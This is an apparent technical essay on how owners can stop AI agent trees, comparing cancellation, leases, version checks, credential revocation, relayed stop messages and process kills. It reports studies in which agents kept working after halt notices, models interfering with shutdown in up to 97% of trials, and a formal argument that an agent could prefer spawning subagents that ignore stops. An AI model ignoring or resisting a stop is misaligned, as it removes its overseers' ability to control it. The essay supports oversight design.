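OpenClaw has since removed that ledger. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, each part of the system now manages its own work, and users inspect subagents and scheduled jobs separately. Each record may well be more accurate because the part that runs the work also keeps the record, but the owner has no single place to look. A task can also disappear from a list while it is still running. If OpenClaw can't verify who is running a subagent, it stops counting the subagent as active after two hours, or after the configured time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer.

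The owner also has to use the right words in the right place. OpenClaw recognises "stop", "please stop" and a few dozen similar phrases, but only when the phrase is the whole message. "Stop closing accounts" isn't on its list, so it would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. In Claude Code, replying `/stop` from the agent view ends a session immediately, but if the row is a plain shell command, the reply goes to that command as typed input.

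Under OpenClaw's rules, the owner's one-word "stop" would cancel the assistant, A, A1 and B. If the assistant had started the export as an independent service, the export would continue. OpenClaw suggests asking the agent to kill such a process by its identifier, so the owner would have to start a new turn with the assistant that had just stopped. The 02:00 check is in the scheduler, outside the tree of subagents that `/stop` cancels, so the owner would have to cancel it separately. The refund request has already been sent. The owner would therefore have to remember both the export and the check.

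The case for requiring a stop by name is much stronger when work would otherwise end by accident than when someone deliberately stops it. A lost connection or the end of a turn is poor evidence that anyone wants the work to end. When the owner says "stop" without naming anything, it is safer to cancel the whole tree and list whatever survives. OpenClaw's current `/stop` does most of this, but it exempts background services, so the owner still has to know about them to stop them. Unrecorded work needs a limit that doesn't depend on finding it, such as a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

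## The view that a stop should remove permission to act

Ending work when its parent ends and stopping it by name both depend on a cancellation reaching the running work. A broken connection can lose the cancellation, the work may run for a long time without checking for one, and work that nobody recorded never gets one. The alternative is to block the work where it takes effect. A1 can close an account only by sending a request to the shop's database. If the database rejects A1's requests from the moment the owner says "stop", the remaining accounts stay open even if the stop never reaches A1.

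The harness then no longer needs a complete list of running agents. Instead, someone has to know every system the agents can act on, and each of those systems has to check for permission. This is a good trade for the clean-up, because one database handles every closure, however many subagents request them. It's a worse trade for an agent that can also write files, send email and spend money.

### Nelson's four ways to deal with orphans

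The approach goes back to research on *remote procedure calls*, which let a program on one computer run a function on another as if it were local. If the caller's computer crashes, the function keeps running as an *orphan*. In his doctoral thesis, *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson (1981) designed four ways to deal with orphans.

In *extermination*, each computer keeps a list of the computers that have called it and a list of the computers it has called, both on storage that survives a crash. When it restarts, it tells every computer on the second list to kill the work it had asked for. Each of those computers kills that work and passes the instruction on to any computers it had called. A program can also use extermination to abandon a call on purpose, which is close to what the shop owner wants. Extermination adds almost no work to normal calls, but it can't finish if one of the computers is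 down or cut off.

Under *expiration*, each call carries an expiry time, which any further calls made on its behalf inherit. Each computer kills expired work without needing a message, so this works even when the network has split in two. But a short limit kills healthy work, so Nelson proposed a limit of minutes or more, as a fallback for when extermination fails. The caller must then wait one limit period for the last call to expire, a second because each computer looks for expired work only once per limit period, and the largest possible difference between the computers' clocks. With a five-minute limit and clocks that agree to within 10 seconds, the wait is 10 minutes and 10 seconds.

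*Reincarnation* does not require matching clocks. A computer that can't complete an extermination declares a new *epoch* and includes it in all its later messages. Any computer that receives a message from a later epoch than its own kills everything it is doing for other computers and moves to the new epoch. It ignores calls from older epochs and replies to them with the current epoch. *Gentle reincarnation* spares healthy work. Before killing anything, a computer checks with the computer that requested the work, which checks with its own caller, and so on back to the origin.

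Nelson compared the methods on a network of eight computers with eleven remote calls between them. One computer crashes and leaves five orphans:

| Method | What ends the orphans | Drawback in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The crashed computer restarts and has them killed | Works only if that computer comes back soon |
| Expiration | Each computer kills them when their time runs out | The caller has to wait |
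| Reincarnation | Each computer kills all its remote work on meeting the new epoch | Five healthy calls die as well |
| Gentle reincarnation | Each computer kills work whose origin it can't confirm | Three computers without orphans have to check anyway |

Nelson ranked gentle reincarnation below expiration because a new epoch eventually spreads to every computer, so one failed call between three computers could set off checks on millions. He implemented none of the four designs, so his comparison rests on reasoning about them.

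Reincarnation also guarantees less than the other methods. Nelson accepted that an orphan might keep running for a while, provided that each computer killed it before starting new work for the same caller. People who want a stop to remove permission similarly accept that work may keep running, as long as it can no longer do harm.

### Argus and the delayed request

Argus was a programming language and system from MIT for programs that run across several computers. It grouped their steps into *actions*, which either complete or leave no effect. An action could start further actions on other computers. In *Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, Walker (1984) aimed to detect every orphan before it could read inconsistent data, without killing any work that was not orphaned.

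When an action aborts, its computer adds the action's identifier to a list of aborted actions. Calls, replies and several other kinds of message carry the sender's copy of this list. The receiving computer merges the copy into its own list, kills any local work that descends from a listed action, and refuses requests from such work. An identifier shows an action's ancestors, so one entry is enough to cover the aborted action and all its descendants.

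Walker gives an example with two values, x and y, that are stored on different computers and must always be equal. Both start at 0. Action A reads x and sends a request to y's computer, but the network delays it. A then aborts. Action B changes x to 1, and the reply it gets from x's computer carries A's identifier. B then changes y to 1, and its request carries the identifier to y's computer, which has not been sent a separate cancellation for A. When A's request finally arrives, with the outdated information that x is 0, y's computer finds A on its list of aborted actions and refuses the request.

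Argus used counters to handle crashes. Each computer raised its counter whenever it recovered from a crash, and messages carried the counts the sender had. If an action depended on something a computer had done before its latest crash, the action's record showed an old count for that computer, and any receiver with the newer count refused the action's requests.

This would be too slow for the shop, because news of a stop would reach the database only when some later message happened to carry it. In Argus, an orphan could waste effort or read bad data during the delay but couldn't make a lasting change, because an action's changes became permanent only when its outermost ancestor completed. But each of A1's closures takes effect at once, so the owner's stop has to go directly to the database.

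Argus's list of aborted actions also grew too long to send with so many messages. Walker proposed giving an action and its descendants a shared deadline, which healthy work could extend. Once the deadline had passed, plus an allowance for clock differences, every computer could remove the action from its list, since no work that depended on the action could still be valid. Walker thought the clocks only needed to agree to within a few minutes. When he wrote, he knew of no working implementation of orphan detection. A later thesis, *Performance Measurement of Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, reports that Argus got one, that the amount of extra data made it impractical, and that the thesis project added deadlines to fix this.

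### Leases

A *lease* is permission that lapses after a set time unless someone renews it. Nelson describes an early version by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, in which remote calls had short deadlines. When a deadline passed, the work could request more time through its chain of callers, back to the origin. If a computer in that chain had crashed, the work ended.

In the shop, a small permission service could do this for agents:

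1. Before it starts, A1 gets a 60-second lease on the clean-up.
2. Every 30 seconds, A1's harness asks the service to renew the lease for another 60 seconds.
3. When the owner says "stop", the service refuses further renewals.
4. When the lease runs out, A1 may no longer close accounts.

If the harness can reach A1, it should also send a cancellation, which will usually work sooner. The lease matters when the harness can't reach A1. In the worst case, A1 renews just before the connection breaks and can then close 30 more accounts in the next 60 seconds. If A1's clock is 2 seconds behind the service's, it has 62 seconds.

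Where the check happens matters even more. Suppose A1 checks its lease only before each 40-second step. A step that starts just before the lease expires will run for almost 40 seconds afterwards, so A1 could act for nearly 100 seconds and close about 50 accounts.

Shorter leases reduce the damage but increase the load on the service and the risk of accidental stops. With 600 agents renewing every 30 seconds, the service handles 20 renewals a second, which is a light load. If the leases lasted 10 seconds and agents renewed them every 5, it would handle 120 a second, and an unreachable A1 could close only 5 more accounts. But then a 10-second network fault would halt all 600 agents, although nobody had asked them to stop. Detached tasks are meant to prevent this kind of accidental ending. The right length depends on how much harm an agent can do before its lease expires and how often connections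 fail.

### Why a lease also needs a version number

If only A1 checks its lease, a pause at the wrong moment defeats the check. Suppose A1 runs on a laptop, and the owner sends the stop from a phone. Each stop or revision of the clean-up also raises a *version number* in the database, and every request carries the number that was current when A1 got its permission:

| Time | What happens | Current version |
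|---|---|---|
| 16:05:00 | A1 renews its 60-second lease | 7 |
| 16:05:50 | A1 checks the lease and has 10 seconds left, but the laptop goes to sleep before the request leaves | 7 |
| 16:06:30 | The owner says "stop" | 8 |
| 17:30:00 | The laptop wakes and A1 sends the request it had already checked | 8 |

With a lease alone, the account closes almost an hour and a half after the stop. A1 checked its lease, which was valid at the time. A second check just before sending would shorten the gap, but the laptop could still sleep between that check and the request. The network can also delay a request after it has left, as happened to action A in Walker's example.

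With the version number, the late request arrives carrying a 7, the database compares it with 8, and the account stays open. The check has to happen at the receiver, in the same transaction as the change:

```
stop(job):
    raise the job's version number in the database

close_account(account, job, version, lease_end):
    in one transaction:
        if version is older than the job's current version: refuse
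        if the database's clock is past lease_end: refuse
        close the account
```

If the database checked the number first and closed the account in a separate step, a stop could arrive between the two steps and the database would still close the account.

Version numbers work most easily when a replacement takes over. The new worker's first request carries the higher number, which lets the receiver refuse the old worker. Nelson's epochs spread in much the same way. After an outright stop there is no replacement, so the harness has to write the new number to the database itself. If it can't reach the database, it shouldn't tell the owner that the stop has taken effect. Even then, A1's permission runs out within about a minute, because the database also checks the lease's expiry time against its own clock.

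This would leave 5 or 6 accounts closed after the stop at four in the afternoon, which comes 10 seconds into one of A1's steps. It could also block the 02:00 check without anyone having to remember it, because the check would start with an old version number. That works only if the check can't fetch a new number when it starts.

### Version numbers inside the model server

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies version numbers to the *model server*, the program that runs a language model on graphics processors and sends its text to the harness. When a harness aborts a request, the server may already have text queued and computation under way. In 18 trials with vLLM, a widely used model server, 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) from aborted requests still reached the receiving program. If some of those tokens completed a tool call, a carelessly written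 harness might run it after the stop.

Their system, RETIRE, is a modified vLLM that separates two things an ordinary server ties together. A request determines which memory and processor time the work uses. A version determines whether the results may still reach the user or affect later work. One version can cover several requests, such as all those belonging to an abandoned plan. When the harness replaces the plan, RETIRE goes through five stages:

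1. **Advance** raises the version number, so the server rejects any output that carries the old one, including text already in a queue.
2. **Fence** starts no more of the old work and halts the computation in progress at the next safe point.
3. **Align** works out which finished computation the replacement can safely reuse.
4. **Resume** starts the replacement under the new number.
5. **Reclaim** frees the old work's memory later, so the replacement doesn't have to wait for it.

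A stop uses the same revocation but does not start a replacement. RETIRE checks the version at several points, the last just before the server returns text to the program that requested it. In the tests, no obsolete text reached that program.

Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA also measured speed. In one test, the user revised the task 1.1 seconds into the model's reading of an 8,192-token prompt, and the new prompt shared 90% of the old one. The first token of the replacement took a median of 1,127 milliseconds with vLLM's ordinary abort and a restart from nothing, and 951 milliseconds with RETIRE. The median saving across paired runs was 17.1%. Halting the old work sooner saved 5.6% on its own, and reusing finished computation saved 10.3%. When vLLM's own cache still held all the reusable computation, the two systems were within 2% of each other. When nobody revised anything, RETIRE's checks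 slowed text generation by about 1%.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of real interruptions. They used the busiest two minutes, with 24 interruptions, from a month of recorded coding-agent use that had 751. The ordinary server had up to 22 obsolete pieces of work running at once and delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens. Only 3 of the 9 final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, all 9 did, and the server delivered no obsolete tokens. The test used heavy load and artificial prompts that shared no text, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

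RETIRE removes the old work's authority at once and then also ends the work, because obsolete work takes processor time away from its replacement. On one long prompt, it cut the time needed to halt the old computation from 3.2 seconds to 0.13 seconds. But RETIRE controls only the model server, and Zhang and colleagues leave actions in the outside world to the harness. RETIRE therefore couldn't interrupt a tool call that was already closing accounts, though it could keep A1's model from delivering another request to close them.

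### Revocable credentials and checks on every action

Most outside systems don't check version numbers, but they do require a *credential*, such as a password, key or token. If each agent has its own credential, a stop can revoke it. How soon the revocation takes effect depends on how the receiver checks the credential. Some receivers check with the issuer at every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next one. Others accept a signed token and check only its signature and expiry time, which is faster, but the token keeps working until it expires. With a signed token that lasted 10 minutes, A1 could close 300 accounts after the owner had revoked the token.

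*Per-action re-authorisation* goes further and requires a new decision before each action. Before A1 closes an account, the database or a separate service checks whether A1 may close this account, as part of this job, right now. The decision can depend on whether the owner has stopped the job and on how many accounts A1 has already closed. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, it adds 1% to the 2 seconds that A1 spends on each account. The percentage would be far higher for work that makes thousands of small requests.

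A permission check made too early has the same weakness as a lease. If A1 gets permission and then pauses, the permission may be out of date by the time A1 acts. So the receiver should make the check itself, or the permission should carry a version number for the receiver to check.

Every agent also depends on the permission service. When it goes down, the shop has to choose between refusing everything, which halts healthy agents, and allowing everything, which leaves the owner unable to stop anything. Refusing is safer for closing accounts and paying refunds, but the shop could reasonably allow agents to read a product list.

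Some receivers will only ever check a key. For these, the shop can put a *gateway* between the agents and the receiver, a program that holds the payment company's key and forwards the agents' requests. The agents never see the key, and after a stop the gateway forwards none of their requests. This is probably the most practical version of the idea for a small business, because it needs no help from the payment company. It fails if an agent can find the key somewhere else, for example in a settings file on the same machine.

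### Where removing permission falls short

The biggest limit is that receivers have to check whether permission still holds. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how much common governance the agents share. When one organisation governs every agent, it controls the whole system. When several organisations share an environment, the controls depend on rules they have agreed, and on the open internet there is no central authority. The shop can add a version check to its own database this week, but it can only ask the payment company to do the same. Local work is another gap, because if the export script has already read the customer records, it can write them to disk without any further permission check.

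Shared credentials limit how precise a stop can be. If the assistant, A, A1 and B all use the shop's one database password, revoking it to stop A1 also cuts off B, and possibly the shop's website. To stop only the clean-up, the harness has to issue each subagent a separate credential when it starts. It could name the credentials the way Argus identified actions, so that A1's shows it descends from A. Refusing the credentials of A and everything below it would then end the clean-up without affecting B. This stops working if A gives A1 a copy of its own key, because the system receiving their requests can't tell them apart.

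Revocation, like cancellation, does not undo anything already done, such as a refund that the payment company has accepted. Argus could reverse an aborted action because it kept the old version of each object until the outermost action completed. A1 makes each closure final as it goes.

Losing permission abruptly can itself cause damage. Walker noticed this with objects that only one process at a time may use, because a process killed while holding one might leave it half changed. His options were to wait for the process to release the object, which might never happen, or to crash that part of the program and restore it from saved data. Similarly, closing an account might take two requests, one to close it and one to cancel the customer's subscription. If the version number goes up between them, the customer loses the account and keeps paying. The shop could combine both changes in one transaction,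 or let A1 finish any account it has already started.

Cleanup needs an exception, as it does in a cancelled Trio scope. The stop could immediately withdraw A1's right to close accounts but let it keep writing to the log for another 30 seconds or so. Somebody has to decide in advance which rights to leave for cleanup, and those rights should be narrow, because a faulty agent will have them too.

Finally, a refusal doesn't end A1's loop. The harness keeps sending paid requests to the model, which receives the refusal as another tool result. If that result only reads "permission denied", the model may try again or look for another way to close the accounts. The refusal should at least include a notice that the owner has stopped the clean-up.

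## The view that agents should be told to stop and pass the message on

If the database refuses A1's requests, the accounts are safe, but A1 isn't told why. The fourth view is that the agents should be told to stop. The harness gives the owner's "stop" to the assistant as a message, and the assistant winds up its own work and tells A and B to do the same. A then tells A1. This is slower than a cancellation signal and depends on language models following instructions. The argument for it is that the agents have information that no other part of the system has.

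### What only the agents have on record

Some of that information is about where it is safe to stop. Suppose again that closing an account takes two requests, one to close it and one to cancel the customer's subscription. The harness can detect only that a command is running. If A1 makes the requests itself, its conversation shows that the sixth account is closed but the customer's subscription is still active, so A1 can cancel the subscription before ending.

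Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe a harder case in *Corrigibility*. An agent has started constructing a building when it receives a shutdown signal. Halting all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. They leave open which of these should count as shutting down.

The agents also have a record of what they delegated and how. The assistant started A through the harness, the export through a command line and the 02:00 check through a scheduler. Suppose it also emailed the shop's bookkeeper to ask her to close ten business accounts by hand. She isn't on any list of running agents, and she has her own login, so revoking the agents' permissions wouldn't affect her. But the email is in the assistant's conversation, so the assistant can write to her again and ask her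 to stop.

The owner may not use a fixed command. "Hold on" could mean that they want everything to end, or only that they want to check one name on the list. A program that matches set phrases can't distinguish the two, but a model can use the rest of the conversation. If the meaning is still unclear, the assistant should pause the closures and ask, because a two-minute pause does the shop almost no harm, while wrongly closing an account may lose it a customer.

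### How the message travels

In the shop, a relayed stop would go through these steps:

1. The owner types "stop". The harness adds it to the assistant's conversation and includes it in the next request to the model.
2. The assistant's model replies with tool calls that message A and B, kill the export script and delete the 02:00 entry.
3. The harness carries out those calls and puts the messages in the queues for A and B.
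4. At its next step, A's model receives the message and sends one to A1.
5. A1's model receives that message after its current tool call returns. It starts no more closures and reports which accounts it has closed.

The model doesn't run during a tool call, so all 20 accounts in A1's current step will close. More will close if the message takes longer to reach A1 than the 30 seconds left in that step, and every level of the tree adds some delay.

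Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* documents two functions of this kind that plugins (add-on programs) use to supervise subagents in Hermes, an agent harness. The `steer` function queues text for the subagent's next "iteration boundary", the gap between one step and the next. It returns "true" if the subagent is still accepting messages, which confirms only that the text is in the queue. The `cancel` function asks the subagent to interrupt itself at its next safe boundary and returns `CANCEL_REQUESTED`. Hermes doesn't report that the subagent has ended until a later check finds it in a final state.

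### Where the relay can fail

The parent may be unable to receive the message while its subagent is running. If A started A1 with a call that returns only when A1 has finished, A can't take its next step until A1 has closed every account on the list. A harness that relies on parents to relay stops therefore has to start subagents in the background or be able to interrupt the wait.

The message can also change as it is passed on. The assistant might turn "stop" into "the owner would like to pause the clean-up", and A might turn that into "finish up when convenient". A1 could then work through the rest of the list and still be following its instructions. This would be less likely if each parent forwarded the owner's exact words along with its own instructions.

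Long conversations create another problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text, so harnesses summarise or cut the older parts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations with a method that favours the newest and most relevant content, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A new "stop" would probably be kept, but the command that started the export two hours earlier might not be, and then the assistant would have no record of the export. This weakens the best argument for relaying, because the agent's record of its delegated work is least reliable on long jobs, where it may have delegated a lot.

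A parent may also end before it passes the message on. If A crashes, another agent may not be able to tell A1 to stop. In Hermes, for example, `steer` refuses to deliver text to a subagent that belongs to a different parent session. If the whole Hermes process exits, its subagents end too, but in a system whose subagents survive, A1 would keep running as an orphan.

Small failure rates add up when agents have to relay a stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent handles a stop correctly 95% of the time and that failures are independent. A1 stops only if the assistant relays the message, A relays it and A1 obeys, which happens about 86% of the time. One more layer lowers this to 81%. The harness can avoid the problem by sending the owner's message to every agent in the tree at once, so that whether A1 stops depends only on A1.

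### A condition on creating agents

*Corrigibility*, a paper on keeping very capable AI systems under human control, contains a stricter demand. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new systems or modifies itself. Under the last condition, a corrigible agent may create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

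In the shop, A should not start A1 unless A1 will stop when told. This is a better safeguard than requiring A to pass the message on. It applies when A1 starts, so it still protects the owner if A has ended by the time they type "stop".

Soares and colleagues also showed why it is hard to build this into an agent's goals. They consider an agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected value, and a shutdown button that its programmers may press. `U_N` is the value the agent gets from its normal work, and `U_S` rewards it for shutting down properly. One way to combine them is to compensate the agent if somebody presses the button:

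```
U = U_N              if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)       if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]
```

Here `a` is the agent's first action and `E` means the expected value. The compensation `f(a)` makes the two cases equally good for the agent, so it won't pay any cost just to make a press more or less likely. But suppose A is such an agent. It can start A1 with code that responds to a stop, which slows the clean-up slightly, or without it:

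| | A1 responds to a stop | A1 ignores a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the clean-up if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Value of the shutdown if somebody presses | 50 | 0 |
| Compensation | 99 − 50 = 49 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Total if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 50 + 49 = 99 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

A prefers the A1 that ignores a stop, because the compensation makes up for everything A would lose in a bad shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that A has this preference however small the gain and however large the harm. Telling the agent to protect the shutdown above all else doesn't work either, since it might spend huge resources checking again and again that it can be shut down. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

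Current language-model agents don't maximise an explicit formula like this one, so the proof doesn't predict what A would do. Soares and colleagues call their examples toy models. The condition on new agents is still useful, and a harness can largely meet it without relying on the parent's goals, by giving every subagent, at launch, a way to be stopped.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both train their models to follow them. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then developers', then users'. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the owner's "stop" replaces the owner's request to close the accounts.

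Tool results have no authority by default, so the authority of A's message depends on how it reaches A1. If the harness delivers it as a user message, A1's model should obey it. If it arrives inside a tool result, the model should treat it as information unless a higher instruction has given it authority. A developer can give it that authority by writing in A1's starting instructions that a stop from its parent is binding.

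OpenAI also says that when a message could be either a follow-up or a change of subject, the model should "err on the side of assuming that the earlier context is still relevant". That is sensible in conversation, but a model that applied it to "hold on" might keep closing accounts. These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 revision, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another from October 2026.

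*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It says Claude should comply if Anthropic genuinely wants to pause it or stop one of its actions, because doing nothing is "rarely going to be harmful". Claude may object, but it shouldn't ignore the instruction. More generally, it shouldn't use illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage to prevent an appropriate principal from stopping an ongoing action.

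Askell and colleagues also warn that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting, and compare this to a surgeon who stops partway through an operation. The warning is about cases where Claude itself has doubts, so it gives A1 no reason to override the owner. But it does support letting A1 cancel the sixth customer's subscription before stopping.

When one Claude directs others, the constitution treats it as "an operator and/or user" for its subagents, an operator being a business or person who builds on Claude. A1 should therefore treat a stop from A as an instruction, but A treats what its subagents send back only as information. If the owner opens A1's session and stops it there, A1 tells A, but A doesn't have to treat that as an order and could start a replacement to finish the list. The harness should therefore tell A directly that the owner has stopped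 the work.

A model also has to judge whether a stop is genuine. Askell and colleagues say Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic or an operator, but can be less wary when the message asks for more caution, as a stop usually does. But this may let anyone who can slip text into the conversation halt the work.

### Whether models stop when told

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested what agents do when a stop arrives in the middle of a task. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes over a remote connection and then write a summary. After the first or second command, all agents except a control group received a notice telling automated agents to issue no further commands and report why they had stopped. In half of these runs the notice was at the end of the command's output, and in the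 other half it was a separate message in the conversation.

| Notice | Runs | Agents that stopped | Agents that mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| None (control) | 20 | All finished the task | Nothing to mention |

After the notice, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. Those that received the notice as a message tended to finish the check and write the summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop.

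The test used two old OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Each combination of model, timing and type of notice had five runs. The remaining commands were few and harmless, and Munirathinam acknowledges that some agents may have been wrapping up, which the test counts as failing to stop.

Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the notice in the output of the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. But under OpenAI's ranking, a model shouldn't take orders from a command's output, since any server or web page could otherwise halt any agent. The 20 runs with a message in the conversation are better evidence about relayed stops, and no agent stopped in those.

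Timing also seems to matter. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs when a notice prohibiting automated access appeared as it connected. So agent A may be more reliable at not starting new subagents than A1 is at abandoning a half-finished list.

In 2025, Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials in which a model learned partway through a task that its environment would shut down before it could finish. Munirathinam recounts that several models interfered with the shutdown, in the worst case 97% of the time, even when instructed to allow it.

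In all of these tests, one agent worked alone. None measured whether a parent passes a stop on, whether the wording stays the same, or whether a subagent obeys its parent as readily as it would a person, so the 95% in the example above could be far too high.

### The case for stopping agents from outside

People who want enforcement outside the model see these results as a reason not to ask the model to stop at all. Munirathinam also tested an interceptor, a piece of code in the harness that scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the agent's loop when it finds one. With six models on a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs. When the same models only received the notice, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other five models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100. The interceptor's result shows that the code works, because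 it ends the loop whatever the model does.

A more basic objection is that the stop shouldn't depend on the judgement of an assistant that may have misunderstood the job. The owner may be stopping the clean-up because the assistant has counted seasonal customers as inactive, for example, and an assistant that made that mistake may also misjudge which work the stop covers.

This is a strong argument for having the harness cancel everything it can reach, without waiting for a model. It doesn't help with the bookkeeper, and the interceptor protects only loops that run inside it. Soares and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, a sufficiently capable agent might find ways around even limits that look solid to their designers. They would rather build agents that have no incentive to resist.

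In the shop's case, the harness should first halt A, A1 and B and withdraw the right to close accounts, then ask the assistant what else it has started. If the assistant remembers the email, it can tell the bookkeeper to stop. The owner is no worse off if it forgets the export than if the harness hadn't asked. The assistant needs a few more steps for this, so the harness has to keep the assistant's loop running for a while, then end it whether or not the answer is complete.

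## Asking running work to stop and killing it

A harness that halts A1 without waiting for a model can stop A1's account-closing command in two ways. In *cooperative cancellation*, the harness sets a flag or sends a signal, and the work ends itself when it next reaches a stop check. In *forced termination*, the harness ends the work from outside, without relying on it to stop itself.

A command that is asked to stop can do so only at its stop checks, as A1's 20-account call showed. Killing the command doesn't depend on stop checks, but it can interrupt the work at any point, including after an account is closed and before the customer's subscription is cancelled.

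Programming language designers have mostly settled on asking a task to stop rather than killing it. *Cancellation in Systems* (Sethi, Pan and colleagues, 2022) notes that Java, C# and Go don't support killing a task from outside. Java used to, and what happened there explains much of the distrust of killing.

### Why Java gave up killing threads

A *thread* is one of several strands of work that a program runs at the same time. Threads share the program's memory, so a thread normally locks a piece of data before changing it, and the others wait. Java's `Thread.stop` let one thread kill another by raising an error in it at any point in its work. According to OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), killing a thread this way released every lock it held.

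Suppose a thread is moving a customer from a list of active accounts to a list of closed ones. It locks both lists and deletes the customer from the first, but another thread stops it before it adds the customer to the second. The locks are released, so the rest of the program can now use the lists even though the customer is on neither. OpenJDK calls such data *damaged* and warns that a program using it may behave arbitrarily, sometimes in ways that are hard to detect. The stopped thread also dies silently, so the user gets no warning. Keeping the locks would be no better, because any thread that needed the lists would wait forever.

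Oracle's *JDK 1.1 for Solaris Developer's Guide* advised programmers in the 1990s not to use Java's `Thread.stop`, which forces a thread to end, though OpenJDK's *Remove Thread.stop*, the proposal to delete the method, dates the warning to JDK 1.2. Since JDK 20 the method has only raised an error, and OpenJDK approved its removal for JDK 26. Java programmers use `interrupt` instead, which sets a flag on the thread. Operations such as sleeping check the flag automatically, but a loop that only calculates needs code to test it.

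How far this lesson applies to agents depends on where the work runs. Killing a thread inside the harness could damage the harness's memory, so if the loops of A, A1 and B run there, the harness should ask them to end. A1's command runs in a separate process with its own memory, so killing it can't damage the harness in this way. It can still leave a customer's records half changed, but databases, unlike Java's threads, undo a transaction if the program dies partway through it.

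### A request, a grace period and a kill

Unix systems, which include Linux and macOS, offer both methods for processes. The signal SIGTERM asks a process to end, and a program can respond by cleaning up first or can ignore it. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the process at once, without letting it run any more of its code. The usual practice is to send SIGTERM, allow a *grace period*, and send SIGKILL only if the process is still running:

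```
stop(command):
    send SIGTERM
    wait until the command ends or the grace period runs out
    if the command is still running:
        send SIGKILL
        wait until the command ends
```

`docker stop` asks a Docker container to stop and, by default, kills it if it is still running after 10 seconds. ConnectOnion, an agent framework, uses the same sequence with a short grace period for commands that its agents run.

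The grace period should cover the longest gap between stop checks plus the longest cleanup. If A1's command checks after every account and needs 3 seconds to write its log, the total is 5 seconds. If it checks only after all 20 accounts, it may need 43 seconds. With a 10-second grace period, that second version would keep running after the stop request, close 5 more accounts, and be killed before writing its log.

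A process must also give its children a shorter grace period than its parent gives it. Suppose A1 runs in its own process, and both the main harness and A1's process allow 10 seconds. The main harness asks A1's process to end, and A1's process asks the account-closing command to end. Ten seconds later, the main harness kills A1's process just before that process would have killed the command, orphaning the command. If A1's process allowed only 6 seconds, it would have time to kill the command and exit.

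The order of signalling and waiting also matters. In *transport-helper, connect*, Au changed the version-control program Git to end its helper processes whenever it exits. Git sends each helper SIGTERM and then waits for it to exit. Without the signal, Git could hang, because the helper might be waiting for Git to close the connection between them.

A long grace period gives the work more time to clean up but also more time to do harm, unless the shop withdraws A1's permission to close accounts when the period starts.

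### How delays add up down the tree

Suppose the assistant, A and A1 each take steps of up to 40 seconds and check for a stop only between steps. If each agent has to pass the stop on to the next, A1 could keep closing accounts for up to 120 seconds after the stop arrives. This happens if the stop reaches each agent just after it has started a 40-second step.

If `d` is the longest gap between an agent's stop checks, then:

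```
relayed from agent to agent:   delay = d(assistant) + d(A) + d(A1)
sent to every agent at once:   delay = the largest of d(assistant), d(A), d(A1)
```

This leaves out the few seconds that a model needs to write each message.

| How the stop arrives | Longest delay | Accounts closed after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent relays it at its next step | 40 + 40 + 40 = 120 seconds | 60 |
| Every agent gets it at once and checks between steps | 40 seconds | 20 |
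| Every agent gets it at once, and the harness checks before each one-account tool call | 2 seconds | 1 |

The last row needs a change to A1. A single tool call now closes 20 accounts, so a check before every tool call would run only once per step. If A1's model instead requested 20 separate calls in one reply, the harness could check before each of them. Joshi compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop, with checking before every tool and every request to the model. When each item takes 2 seconds, the extra checks add negligible time. The model would have to write a longer reply, but the shop could avoid that by keeping the single call and putting the stop check inside the tool, between accounts.

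These are worst cases. If stops come at random moments, A1's average delay is half as long, or about 30 accounts with a relay and 10 without one. A relayed stop takes longer with each added layer of subagents. With Claude Code's three layers, it could take 160 seconds to end a subagent in the bottom layer, while a stop sent to every agent at once would still take 40.

Sending the stop to every agent doesn't help when one agent has started many others. If A had started ten copies of A1, all of them would end within 40 seconds, but together they could close 200 accounts in that time. Only checking for the stop more often, or having the database refuse the requests, would reduce that number.

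### Workers that learn of a stop when they report in

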